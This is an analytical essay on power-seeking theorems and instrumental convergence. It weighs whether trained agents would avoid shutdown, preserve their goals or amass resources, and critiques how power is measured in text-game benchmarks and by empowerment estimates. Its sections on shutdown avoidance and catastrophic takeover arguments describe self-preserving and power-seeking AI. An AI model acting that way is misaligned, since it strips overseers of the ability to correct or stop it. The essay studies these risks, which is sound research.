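Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns an agent in a state where one action shuts it down and the others let it continue. Neither that state nor any state reachable from it appeared in training. Some of the reachable states are recurrent, meaning the agent can return to them repeatedly. An agent that shuts down receives the shutdown state's reward once, whereas an agent in the dead end in Turner and colleagues' model receives reward at every step.

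Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can expect to make to a recurrent state, where a visit on the first move counts as 1, on the second as γ, on the third as γ², and so on. If V is above 1, the proof only requires swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the recurrent state. If a goal favours shutting down, the shutdown state's single reward must be at least V times the recurrent state's reward, so it is the larger of the two. After the swap, the agent would get the smaller reward once by shutting down, or V times the larger reward by carrying on, so shutting down is no longer optimal.

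For example, suppose the agent can be in the recurrent state on its first move and on every second move after that. With γ at 0.9, V is 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, which is about 5.26. If shutdown is worth 10, the recurrent state is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, the agent does better to shut down, since it gets 10 instead of about 5.26. If the two rewards are swapped, it does better to carry on, since it gets about 52.6 instead of 1.

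If n recurrent states have a V above 1, each goal that favours shutdown has n such swaps, each giving a different goal. This makes the process n-retargetable, so by Theorem 3.6 at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit within the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That share is at least half with one such state and at least 90% with nine. If training picks a goal at random from the set, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1).

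More states qualify when the discount rate γ is higher. A recurrent state where the agent can remain qualifies at up to 22 moves away when γ is 0.9, and up to 459 moves away when γ is 0.99.

The swap must also leave the goal inside the training-compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar reason that it does, because it changes rewards only in states the agent never visited. This reasoning holds if the agent could not have reached those states from its training states. If one untried choice during training would have led to them, raising a reward there could make that choice better than the one the agent learned, and the new goal would no longer fit the training data.

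*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, says the theorem still idealises the agent, but now assumes training-compatibility instead of optimality. This seems right, because the agent must still act optimally for whatever goal it has learned, including in situations it has never encountered, though it no longer has to be optimal for the reward its designers chose.

### The same assumptions in a text game

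Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and ask for further work on how likely they are to hold. The assumptions fit Mujtaba and colleagues' agents poorly, because each agent was trained and scored on the same game with one fixed reward.

| Krakovna and Kramar's assumption | Agents in the text games |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal during training | The scores don't settle this |
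| Training picks the goal at random from the training-compatible set | Makes no difference in scenes the agent has already visited |
| States and actions are finite | Holds if the game's counters have limits |
| No reward is negative | Depends on whether the game deducts points |
| The discount rate is high | Helps only if there are states the agent can keep revisiting |
| The agent cannot reach any training state from the new one | Fails, because training and scoring use the same game |

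The last assumption fails most clearly. Mujtaba and colleagues left out games with more than 2,000 scenes and trained each agent for 50,000 steps, so each agent had at least 25 steps per scene on average. A trained agent tends to repeat the routes it knows, so it may have missed some scenes in training and first reached them during scoring. But the theorem also requires everything reachable from the new scene to be new, and in a branching story an unfamiliar choice can lead back to scenes the agent has already seen.

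In scenes the agent visited during training, every goal in the training-compatible set ranks its learned choice highest by definition, so the theorem isn't needed to predict what it will do there. An agent that took a bribe in training because it led to points will take it again when researchers measure its power, whichever of those goals it has.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies small changes between training and use. Suppose that in one setting every policy within ε of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. The paper proves that in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead" by moving to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. So we shouldn't expect every change of setting, however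 slight, to produce a tendency to avoid shutdown. This result also assumes near-optimal play, so it doesn't cover the text-game agents either.

The requirement that rewards are never negative matters because an agent that loses points on every step has a reason to stop. Gunter and colleagues describe an earlier model in which every reward is negative except at the shutdown state, where it is zero, so an optimal agent shuts down as soon as it can. A text game that took away points for each wasted move would also give an agent a reason to stop.

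A text game may have no recurrent states. A playthrough is a finite series of scenes, and if the story only moves forward, the agent never returns to an earlier state. Then n is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies better to such games, because one can treat each ending as an outcome and count how many endings a choice leaves open.

But that theorem, like the ones about optimal policies, compares many reward functions in the same environment, and Mujtaba and colleagues used only one scoring rule for each game. Combining the ten games doesn't help, because each has its own scenes and endings and their scoring rules are not rearrangements of one another.

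The scores also don't show how retargetable the training process is. DRRN, like DQN, learns by estimating future reward. It evidently finds some points in these games, so it isn't stuck in the first room as DQN was. But if someone moved the points to an ending that the agent never reached during training, those points would not affect what it learned.

Even if all its assumptions held, Krakovna and Kramar's theorem would predict only that the agents avoid shutdown, which in a text game might mean avoiding an early death. It makes no prediction about money or social influence.

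## Objections to predicting behaviour from the theorems

The theorems are about counts of reward functions, but people who worry about AI catastrophe want to know what agents will do and how far they will go. Several philosophers argue that nobody has yet shown how to get from the theorems to such predictions, while Tarsney thinks that part of the convergence thesis survives and proves a version of it. None of them is writing about text games, but a game with a known script and score is a good test of their arguments, because anyone can work out what a player who wants points should do and compare it with the prediction from counting the story's branches.

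### The claim that the argument for catastrophe needs

Thorstad starts from an argument by Joe Carlsmith about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned systems of this kind will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
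4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. Losing it would be an existential catastrophe.

A misaligned system, roughly, has goals that people would not want it to have. Defences of premises 3 and 4 rely on instrumental convergence. If power helps with nearly every goal, many misaligned systems will seek it, and designers will struggle to find a useful goal that power does not help achieve.

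Thorstad replies that Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would be likely to pursue certain useful things, is too weak to support the argument because it doesn't specify how much of those things the agents would pursue. The argument needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that there are several values that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Most people want some money, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world, partly because most people don't find the prospect appealing.

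Scores from a text game can easily obscure the difference between ordinary resource gathering and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A player who picks up ten coins for a ferry and a player who burns down a town for its gold both finish richer than one who picks up nothing, but only burning down the town resembles Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

One common argument for the strong claim assumes that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that such agents would probably pursue some values far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad objects that misalignment alone doesn't make an agent dangerous. An agent that slightly overvalues situations in which humans drink green tea is misaligned but harmless. The argument requires agents that care far too little about human disempowerment, or that care about something else so much that it outweighs the harm.

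Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in smaller ways. One agent, rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then cut down whole forests when it was moved elsewhere. He thinks more capable systems are less prone to this. As evidence, he reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours for research in order to cure cancer quickly; its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act on a real task. In any case, his argument doesn't apply to the DRRN agents, which have no moral knowledge and are about as simple as the agents in his examples.

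### From avoiding shutdown to taking resources

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues is what he calls premise shifting. The theorems come closest to supporting the claim that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity will resist being shut down. That claim matters to the argument for catastrophe because it answers people who say we could just switch the agent off. But it applies only if an agent has such goals, and the theorems don't show that agents will have them.

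Turner and colleagues' conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense would fill the gap. Thorstad considers two arguments for it. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open must take resources from everyone else. But getting rid of other people can also close off options, because nobody is left to deal with, and an agent may value options without being willing to sacrifice everything else for them. The second is that keeping options open is itself power-seeking, since it raises POWER. Thorstad answers that POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve goals, and an agent can want to be well placed to benefit humanity or save the whales.

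In a game, gaining resources can reduce a player's options. Suppose a player can rob and kill a merchant in the second scene. The player would gain gold and a reputation for violence, but lose every later scene in which the merchant offers work, gossip or a map. If those scenes lead to more endings than the gold does, the robbery reduces the player's options. A theorem about keeping options open would then count against predicting the robbery.

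### The Dreamland Problem

Thorstad's second complaint concerns what he calls threat durability. He argues that a danger designers can easily remove isn't much of a danger. In the small environment, an agent chooses between a dead end, a left-hand room and a right-hand room. Designers could replace the dead end with Dreamland, a large network of states that each stand for something harmless, such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can stay where it is or move to any other Dreamland state in one step, but it can never leave.

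A big enough Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the earlier argument that most reward functions favour the right-hand room now implies that most favour Dreamland. Suppose Dreamland has 96 states, the two rooms have four in total, and the agent maximises its average reward per step. If all the rewards are different, the highest one falls in Dreamland in 96% of the ways to rearrange them among the 100 states. In those cases, the agent goes to Dreamland and stays there.

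Anyone who accepts this prediction has to admit that designers could remove the threat by giving agents a Dreamland. One could instead answer that a sophisticated agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same, and would treat Dreamland about as it treats a single shutdown state. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but it gives up on counting states, which was the reason for expecting the agent to avoid shutdown.

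The theorems themselves come out of this unharmed, since they hold for whatever environment one feeds in. The trouble is with using them to forecast, because the forecast depends on which states one treats as different. (Pac-Man's many "game over" screens raised the same difficulty on a smaller scale.)

Suppose Zork1 had an extra maze of 96 identical empty rooms with no way out. The game gives points for treasures and milestones elsewhere, so a player who wants points would stay out of the maze, even if it had a thousand rooms. Counting branches would wrongly predict that this player goes in. Going in would often be a good choice if the points were scattered at random over the enlarged map, because many of them would land in the maze.

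### Permuted values and actual agents

The remaining objection, which Thorstad calls the motivational inertness of involution, is the most serious one for the text games. An involution here is a rearrangement that swaps the values of some pairs of states. Thorstad's example uses the same small environment, with an entry state that the agent must pass through to get into each room. The agent values shutdown at 3, each of the left room's two inner states at 2, each of the right room's two inner states at 1, and everything else at 0.

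Swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one state in the right room gives a different agent, and swapping it with the value of one state in the left room gives another. Here is what each choice is worth from the starting point when γ is 0.9, assuming that the 3 in the left room lands on the state where the agent can stay:

| Value of shutdown | Values in left room | Values in right room | Shut down | Go left | Go right |
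|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 27 | 16.2 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 9 | 16.2 | 24.3 |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 18 | 24.3 | 8.1 |

The agent with the original values shuts itself down, and either swap produces an agent that doesn't. The example needs a fairly patient agent, because the first move into a room earns nothing. With γ at 0.3, all three agents would shut down. For an agent that maximises average reward, shutdown is the single best choice under only about 19% of the rearrangements of these eight numbers.

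But the agent in the top row acts on its own values, and the 81% doesn't affect it. Thorstad suggests that the worry must really be about luck. Perhaps slightly different training could easily have given the agent one of the other arrangements, in which case we should expect many agents like it to avoid shutdown.

He answers with a story about an old lady crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 means that three-quarters of the ways of assigning the four values to the four actions favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

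How far this applies to AI depends on how tightly training fixes an agent's values. Thorstad considers a superintelligence that has learned a good deal about morality from imperfect but reasonable data. The rearrangements would be more plausible for an agent whose training left its values largely undetermined in new situations, which is the case Krakovna and Kramar's model of trained agents tries to describe.

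Some defenders of counting arguments would agree that raw counts are the wrong thing to look at. Turner's post *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong* attacks a counting argument about AI systems that scheme, and a reader points out in a comment that the people usually associated with such arguments don't endorse the version that counts functions. That reply seems fair, but if each possibility must be weighted by how likely training is to produce it, nearly all the difficulty is in working out those weights.

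The reward in a text game is largely known, because someone wrote it down. Suppose a player can reach one ending by retiring to a cottage and nine by going to court, and only one of the ten earns any points. Someone who knew the story's map but not its scoring could reasonably give nine-to-one odds that the player will go to court. Once they learn that the cottage ending earns the points, they should predict that the player will retire there instead.

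### Desires chosen at random

Turner and colleagues' theorems model tasks in a particular way, so a defender of instrumental convergence could hope for better results from a more general model. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) uses decision theory to look for such results. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that we know nothing about her desires. He grants that she has desires and that we should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires, though he thinks one could fairly question both assumptions.

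Sia's desires assign a number to each way the whole world might turn out. Gallow assumes that we expect every world to satisfy her equally well, that our uncertainty about each world is symmetric around that expectation, and that learning how much she likes one world gives us no information about how much she likes the others. For some results, he also assumes that the numbers follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every world.

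Gallow also lets Sia care about what she does as well as what she gets. A world in which she calculates digits of π without interruption differs from one in which she first seizes humanity's resources, and she might prefer either. He calls such choices grand-world decisions, and notes that earlier formal work, including that of Turner and colleagues, usually ignores such differences.

Under these assumptions, when Sia makes a one-off choice between two acts, her random desires are equally likely to favour either, however different their consequences. With more than two acts, she is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. The value of an act with one certain result is as uncertain to us as the value she places on that result, whereas the value of a gamble averages over several results. For an even gamble between two worlds, the spread of possible values is only about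 71% as wide as for a certain result. A wider spread makes an act more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three acts, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance.

Gallow's results for sequences of choices are closer to the theorems. In "Take or Wait?", Sia sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and the strength of her desire for each is drawn independently from the same distribution, she takes the first only if she likes it more than all the others, so she waits with probability 4/5. Gallow finds the same tendency to wait whether Sia commits to a whole plan at the outset or decides afresh each day while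 anticipating her later choices. He therefore agrees that random desires favour choices that allow more choices later.

He denies that this amounts to seeking survival or power. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more later choices, so an agent that commits to plans and has random desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. Adventure stories often offer a similar choice, where staying at home is safe but ends the story, and entering a cave may kill the player but leads to everything else. An agent that prefers more branches would enter the cave.

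Gallow finds some support for another of Bostrom's candidates, preserving one's own desires. If Sia keeps her desires, she can later pick whichever of two results she now prefers, but if she changes them, she will end up with one fixed result. When how much she likes each of the three possible worlds is drawn independently from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with a probability of two in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue against the general idea that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Neither view matters much for a DRRN agent, because it has no move that rewrites its own network.

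Gallow's argument relies heavily on letting Sia have desires about more than results, and this assumption fits the games badly. An agent that learns only from points has no reason to prefer one route over another if both lead to the same treasure in the same number of moves. The simpler assumption that only certain results count is closer to the truth here, which helps Turner and colleagues' case. But we also know the agent's reward, so we have no need to treat its desires as random.

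### More power than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) raises the more basic question of what it takes for an action to promote a goal. If the action must make success more likely, there has to be a baseline for comparison. Sharadin considers several, such as doing nothing, and finds counterexamples to each. For example, if someone will get a job only by sitting still, then sitting still surely promotes getting it, yet it can't be more likely to succeed than doing nothing, since sitting still is a way of doing nothing. He concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action.

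Bostrom's argument depends on what extreme levels of resources are compared with. Acquiring them would help with nearly any goal if the alternative were having none, but that reason makes an agent dangerous only if it can't choose a moderate amount instead. A reason to prefer extreme levels to moderate ones would be worrying, but many goals don't provide one. For example, a person who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and a person who wants to be middle-class is worse off with the million.

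Bostrom's favourite examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating ever more digits of π, for which more resources always seem better. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. Sharadin also argues that even where vast resources would help, seeking them is harder and riskier than seeking a moderate amount, so it may lower the chance of achieving the goal.

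Suppose all the points in a game lie across a river, and a ferryman charges ten coins to cross. The player needs ten coins to score, but having a thousand doesn't help any further. If getting the thousand takes ten robberies, each with a 5% chance of death, the player has only about a 60% chance of surviving to board the ferry.

The example favours Sharadin's argument slightly too much, because the player knows the fare. A player who doesn't know it has a reason to carry more than ten coins, and one who also expects other tolls further on has a reason to carry even more. Uncertainty makes a reserve somewhat useful even for modest goals. How large a reserve is worth the risk depends on the game, which is roughly Sharadin's point.

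### What Tarsney thinks survives

Tarsney responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He agrees that the existing theorems assume too much about goals and environments, and tries to prove something more general. His agents move through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events until they reach one of at least three final outcomes. Each strategy yields a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

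He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and he models our ignorance of its utility function with three conditions: any assignment of utilities is as likely as its rearrangements, no region of possible assignments has probability zero, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

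Tarsney then distinguishes three grades of convergence, according to what such a random agent does when it has to choose between a branch with more power and a branch with less. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose more power, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it does so with probability 1. Which grade one can prove depends on what "a wider range of lotteries" means:

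| What the more powerful branch offers | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery in the other branch, and more | Strict |
| Every lottery in the other branch, with room to improve on each in every direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the other branch's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve on each in every direction | Strict |

A small example shows why a relabelled copy with something extra gives only weak convergence. Going up leads to outcome A with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries. The first gives A 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6, which is the upper lottery with A and B exchanged. The second is the extra one, and gives A 1/6, B 2/3 and C 1/6. C has probability 1/6 in all three lotteries, so the choice depends only on whether the agent prefers A or B. It goes up if it prefers A and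 down if it prefers B, with or without the extra lottery, so adding that lottery doesn't make going down more likely.

Gallow warned that if "power" means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is trivially useful, like free birthday candles. Tarsney grants that his first results are elementary but thinks they have consequences. One is that agents will sometimes take risks to gain power. If a player's best score is 60 in one branch and 80 in another that gives it more power, it should accept up to a 25% risk of ending with nothing to reach the second. The results also apply to survival and information. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, which gives it roughly the same lottery over outcomes as death, and it has other options too. Reading a free map never removes an option, since the player can ignore what it shows. Tarsney is more tentative about money,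 because few resources help with every end.

### Where power can't be ranked

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and the definitions often fail to rank the resulting branches by power. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable because, given only his assumptions about ignorance, no complete ranking of branches by power can match what random agents tend to choose.

The proof for four endings compares two roads. On the first, the player can rule out any one ending, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. On the second, the player can raise the probability of any one ending to 1/2, which leaves the other three at 1/6 each. If three of the endings are worth a point and one is worth nothing, the first road guarantees the point and the second gives it with probability 5/6. If only one ending is worth a point, the first road gives it with probability 1/3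 and the second with probability 1/2. Neither road therefore offers more power for all purposes, and predicting the player's choice requires knowing whether points are common or rare, though not which endings have them.

Tarsney expects convergence to predict behaviour better for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power is almost as good, so most such agents would be inclined to seek it unless their prospects were already very good or the downsides of trying were very large. In a world of many competing agents, where even the most powerful can't come close to absolute power and trying to gain it carries great risks, he thinks convergence may be little help in predicting what agents will do. He doesn't argue that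 real systems will have anything like random goals, though he remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about.

Tarsney's definition of power has an odd consequence for text games. In a story without chance events, a player who knows the whole script starts with absolute power over how the story ends, because they can reach any ending from the first scene. Each choice can only keep or reduce that power. A player who starts as a penniless traveller and becomes king in the last scene therefore has less power at the end than at the start, because they have no endings left to choose from. If power were measured by total money and influence, it would rise throughout the story.

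## How power is measured in text games

MACHIAVELLI measures power in much this way, by adding up the money, influence and other effects that a player's choices produce over a story. Its 134 games work like choose-your-own-adventure books, in which the player reads a scene and picks from a list of options, whereas a Zork1 player types commands. *BELLS* (2024), a framework for testing safeguards on language models, reports 572,322 labelled scenes. That averages over 4,200 per game, but Mujtaba and colleagues found that only two of the 30 games in the test set had more than 2,000 scenes. Either the games outside the test set are much longer or the two counts are based on different definitions of a scene.

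### What the labels record

For each action, the labels give the points and achievements it earns, any of thirteen kinds of wrongdoing (such as deception, stealing and killing) and any harm to other characters' well-being. Four more labels concern power, which Mujtaba and colleagues define as an agent's ability to influence the state of the world. The questions for annotators were more concrete than that:

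| Kind of power | What annotators had to judge |
|---|---|
| Physical, in watts | The physical impact of what the player's character does in the scene |
| Money | The economic impact of what the character does |
| Social influence | How much direct influence the character exerts on others, and on how many |
| Well-being | How well off everyone in the scene is, including the player's character |

The definition is about an ability, but the labels mostly record its use, because the first three questions are about what the character does rather than what the character has. Read literally, they give no credit to a character who keeps a chest of gold for ten scenes, but a lot to one who hands the chest to a stranger. Similarly, a king exerts influence when he issues an order, but not when he stays silent, even if he could have issued the same order.

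The well-being question has a different problem. Its answers give a level of well-being, but Mujtaba and colleagues describe this part of power as influence on other characters' well-being, and they don't explain how they get from one to the other. However they do it, a doctor who cures a village of plague affects many people's well-being and could score as highly as a general who conquers it. Curing the village is certainly influence, but it is not much like the hoarding of resources that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. An agent could therefore get a high total partly by being kind.

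An action gets its labels from the scene it leads to. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) explain that a given choice in a given scene always leads to the same next scene, so they evaluate the choice by looking up the next scene's labels. If a polite request and a threat lead to the same scene, they get the same labels.

The player may also be unable to foresee the labelled effect. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether Jev, a model that answers questions with probabilities, could spot misbehaviour by other models. In the MACHIAVELLI tests, they gave Jev a scene and two options. When they examined cases where Jev confidently disagreed with the labels, they found that the labels recorded the consequence of the chosen option, which neither the scene nor the options revealed.

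Suppose a player can open a letter or burn it, and the next scene reveals that the letter contains a deed to a silver mine. Opening it would count as gaining economic power, but it wouldn't show that the player was greedy. The options do usually give some hint of what will follow. Across four tests of power-seeking, three of them from MACHIAVELLI, the best of Jev's general-purpose questions had a median score of 0.851, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. An agent that has played the same game for 50,000 steps may have opened the letter hundreds of times, so its choice, unlike a first-time reader's, could be a learned response to what the letter brings.

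### The annotated-power formula

Annotated power adds these labels up. For one playthrough, the total for each kind of power is

E = I(c₁) + I(c₂) + … + I(cₙ)

where c₁ to cₙ are the scenes the agent passes through and I is the label for that kind of power in each scene. If the money labels in a three-scene story are 2, 0 and 5, the money total is 7. The agent's annotated power is then

Power = the average, over k playthroughs, of (E for physical + E for money + E for well-being + E for social influence)

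The formula adds watts, money and happiness together. Mujtaba and colleagues don't give a way to convert them to a common scale, and without one, the kind of power with the largest numbers would dominate the total.

To make games comparable, the researchers express each agent's average power as a percentage of the random agent's, so the random agent scores 100. The random agent's average covers 1,000 playthroughs and the trained agent's covers ten. A score of 164 means the agent gained 64% more annotated power than random play did. The researchers report points as a percentage of the total available in the game, but they don't do this for power, so an agent that scores 164 could have taken nearly all the available power or only a tenth of it.

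Dividing by the random agent's total also gives a lot of weight to games in which random play gains little. Suppose a random agent gains 50 units in one game and 2 in another, while a trained agent gains 55 and 6. The trained agent scores 110 and 300, an average of 205, although its total gain is only 17% higher than the random agent's. The real scores vary widely between games. For money, the standard deviation across the ten games was 144, almost as large as the mean.

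### Where annotated power and POWER disagree

Turner and colleagues' theorems use POWER, which measures how well an agent could still do from a given state. Annotated power measures what has already happened, so one player can rank above another on annotated power but below them on POWER.

Suppose two players arrive at court, each with some allies, some money and an annotated power total of 5. One seizes the throne. That scene is labeled 10 for social influence, 8 for money and 2 for physical effects, so the player's total rises to 25, and the story ends. The other player doesn't take the throne and keeps the allies and money. This player's total stays at 5, but the player can still reach four endings, including the one on the throne.

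The new monarch leads the other player five to one in annotated power. We can compare their POWER by treating each ending as a state in which the player stays forever, with a reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and setting γ close to 1. The monarch has one ending left and therefore a POWER of 1/2, while the other player can choose the best of four endings and has a POWER of 4/5.

For instrumental convergence, when an agent gains power matters more than how much it gains, because power that arrives in the last scene cannot be a means to anything later in the story. If a trained agent reliably takes the throne in the last scene, a likely reason is that this ending earns points. If it takes the throne halfway through, with an army and a treasury to use in later chapters, the throne could well be a means, and both measures might then rise together. A total over the whole playthrough doesn't distinguish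 between these two cases.

### How losses count

A player who spends a fortune on soldiers or loses it at cards has less money. Whether annotated power also falls depends on how the label I records a loss, which Mujtaba and colleagues don't specify. They call it a scalar measure, so it could take negative values but need not. Their separate measure of harm counts the scenes in which the well-being value is below zero, so at least some of those values are negative, but this doesn't show how they enter the power total.

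There are three plausible rules, and they give very different totals for the same events:

| What the player does | Losses subtracted | Losses ignored | Size counted in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 100 coins and gives them all away | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Loses 100 coins and earns none | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| Cures ten villagers, then poisons ten others | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The last rule fits the annotators' questions about impact, since poisoning ten people has a large effect on the world, but it would make a reckless gambler look like a power-seeker. Subtracting losses fits the everyday idea of getting richer, but it can distort the scaling. If random play leaves the character about as rich as before, the random agent's money total would be close to zero, and dividing by it would turn a few coins into a huge score.

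If the totals ignore losses, a trained agent could score higher on money than a random agent by gaining and losing more of it, without ever holding more at once.

### Longer stories and forced gains

Summing power over scenes can give a large advantage to an agent that survives longer. If the average scene adds half a unit of power whatever the player chooses, a random agent that dies after 20 scenes collects 10 units, and a trained agent that survives for 60 scenes collects 30, for a score of 300.

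Loops make this worse. Mujtaba and colleagues built a viewer that displays an agent's path through a game, partly to find loops between scenes that lengthen or shorten a playthrough and so change the points it earns. Loops must affect measured power in the same way, because each pass through a labelled scene adds its labels again. If an agent visits the same labelled market stall five times, the stall's labels are counted five times.

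Dividing each total by the number of scenes would solve the simplest version of the problem, but it would not be enough for a story in which a squire becomes a knight and then a general. Later scenes in such a story have larger labels, so an agent that survives to reach them has a higher average per scene as well as a higher total.

Some gains also come from the plot. According to Mujtaba and colleagues, many scenes in these games offer no decision, but the formula counts every scene on the path. If every player who reaches chapter five inherits an estate, the estate adds to each of their scores. Even when the agent has a choice, all the options may have the same labelled effect. Mujtaba and colleagues report that an agent sometimes has only unethical options. The same could happen with power, and the formula would still count the gain.

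A fairer test would compare the option an agent picks with the other options it had. Each option leads to a fixed scene with fixed labels, so a researcher can look them all up. Suppose three options are worth 0, 2 and 4 units of power. A random choice gains 2 on average, so an agent scores +2 for picking the third option and −2 for picking the first. A scene with no choice scores zero. When these scores are averaged over decisions, agents get no credit for an inheritance that they all receive, and an agent that chooses at random scores about zero however long it survives.

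This measure would also miss some power-seeking, because it covers only the next scene. An agent that turns down 4 units now to reach a chapter worth 40 would seem to be avoiding power, even though it was giving up a little to gain more later.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is a way to measure influence over the future without annotators or rewards. The concept comes from information theory, and it measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens later. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, base their version on this quantity, known as mutual information:

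I(action; future state | current state) = the average of log₂ [P(future state | current state, action) / P(future state | current state)]

Suppose a player stands before two doors that lead to different rooms and picks one at random. Before the choice is known, each room has a probability of 1/2. Once it is known, one room has a probability of 1. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the player has one bit of influence over which room comes next. Four doors to four different rooms would give two bits. If all the doors lead to the same room, or if each door opens onto a randomly chosen room, the player has zero bits of influence.

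Empowerment originally meant the highest value this quantity could take if the agent chose its actions in the most informative way. Song and colleagues instead calculate the quantity from the actions the agent actually takes, and average it over the states the agent visits and over nearer and more distant futures. They call the result effective empowerment.

In the throne example, empowerment agrees with POWER. The monarch's story is over, so the monarch can no longer influence what happens and has zero bits of empowerment. If the other player's next choice determines which of the four endings follows, that player has up to two bits.

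In a game with one fixed scoring rule, a player's effective empowerment can fall as the player gets better at the game, even though the same options remain open. For a player choosing between two doors, picking at random gives one bit of effective empowerment, and going left nine times out of ten gives about 0.47 bits. If the player has learned that the treasure is behind the left door and always goes left, effective empowerment at that point is zero, because an observer can predict the outcome equally well without knowing the action. Song and colleagues avoid this in their text games by giving the agent a different goal in each playthrough. A competent agent then goes left when the goal is on the left and right when it is on the right, so both its actions and their outcomes vary.

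They also give a theoretical reason to expect empowerment to track performance, adapted from a 2024 paper by Vivek Myers and colleagues. If every way of spreading reward over the states is equally likely, and the agent tends to favour better actions, then

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where β measures how strongly the agent favours better actions, e is about 2.718, and the average reward includes a bonus for varied behaviour. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of reward on average across goals. As with POWER, that average doesn't tell us how an agent will do on any particular goal. The proof also assumes that the distant future does not depend on the agent's current state, which is false of a story where one choice closes off half the endings.

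### Empowerment in text games and on websites

Computing effective empowerment directly requires counting how often each action leads to each later state. This quickly fails with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" are counted as different states. Song and colleagues avoid this problem with a method called EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents).

EELMA first converts the text of each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that different wordings of the same situation get similar numbers. It then trains a network to pick out the real later observation from a batch that also contains observations from other playthroughs. The network does this once using only the current observation and once using the agent's action as well. If adding the action makes the real later observation much easier to pick out, the action had a lot of influence.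 The estimate of empowerment is the average difference between the network's scores with and without the action.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on two text games much simpler than MACHIAVELLI's. In Gridworld, a language model moves around a small grid with boxes in the way. In Tower of Hanoi, it moves four disks between three rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Both games are small enough to calculate empowerment directly by counting, and the rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and these calculations was between 0.80 and 0.94. In Gridworld, an agent shut in by immovable boxes had very little empowerment, while an agent that could push the boxes aside had more than an agent that only had an open route.

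When another model rewrote the game text in varied language, direct counting had a typical error of 0.302 bits in Gridworld and 0.438 bits in Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.048 and 0.127 bits for EELMA. EELMA's advantage in Tower of Hanoi may be less secure than it appears, because in a further comparison on rewritten text it estimated the game's average empowerment at 0.025 bits, compared with the directly calculated 0.295 bits.

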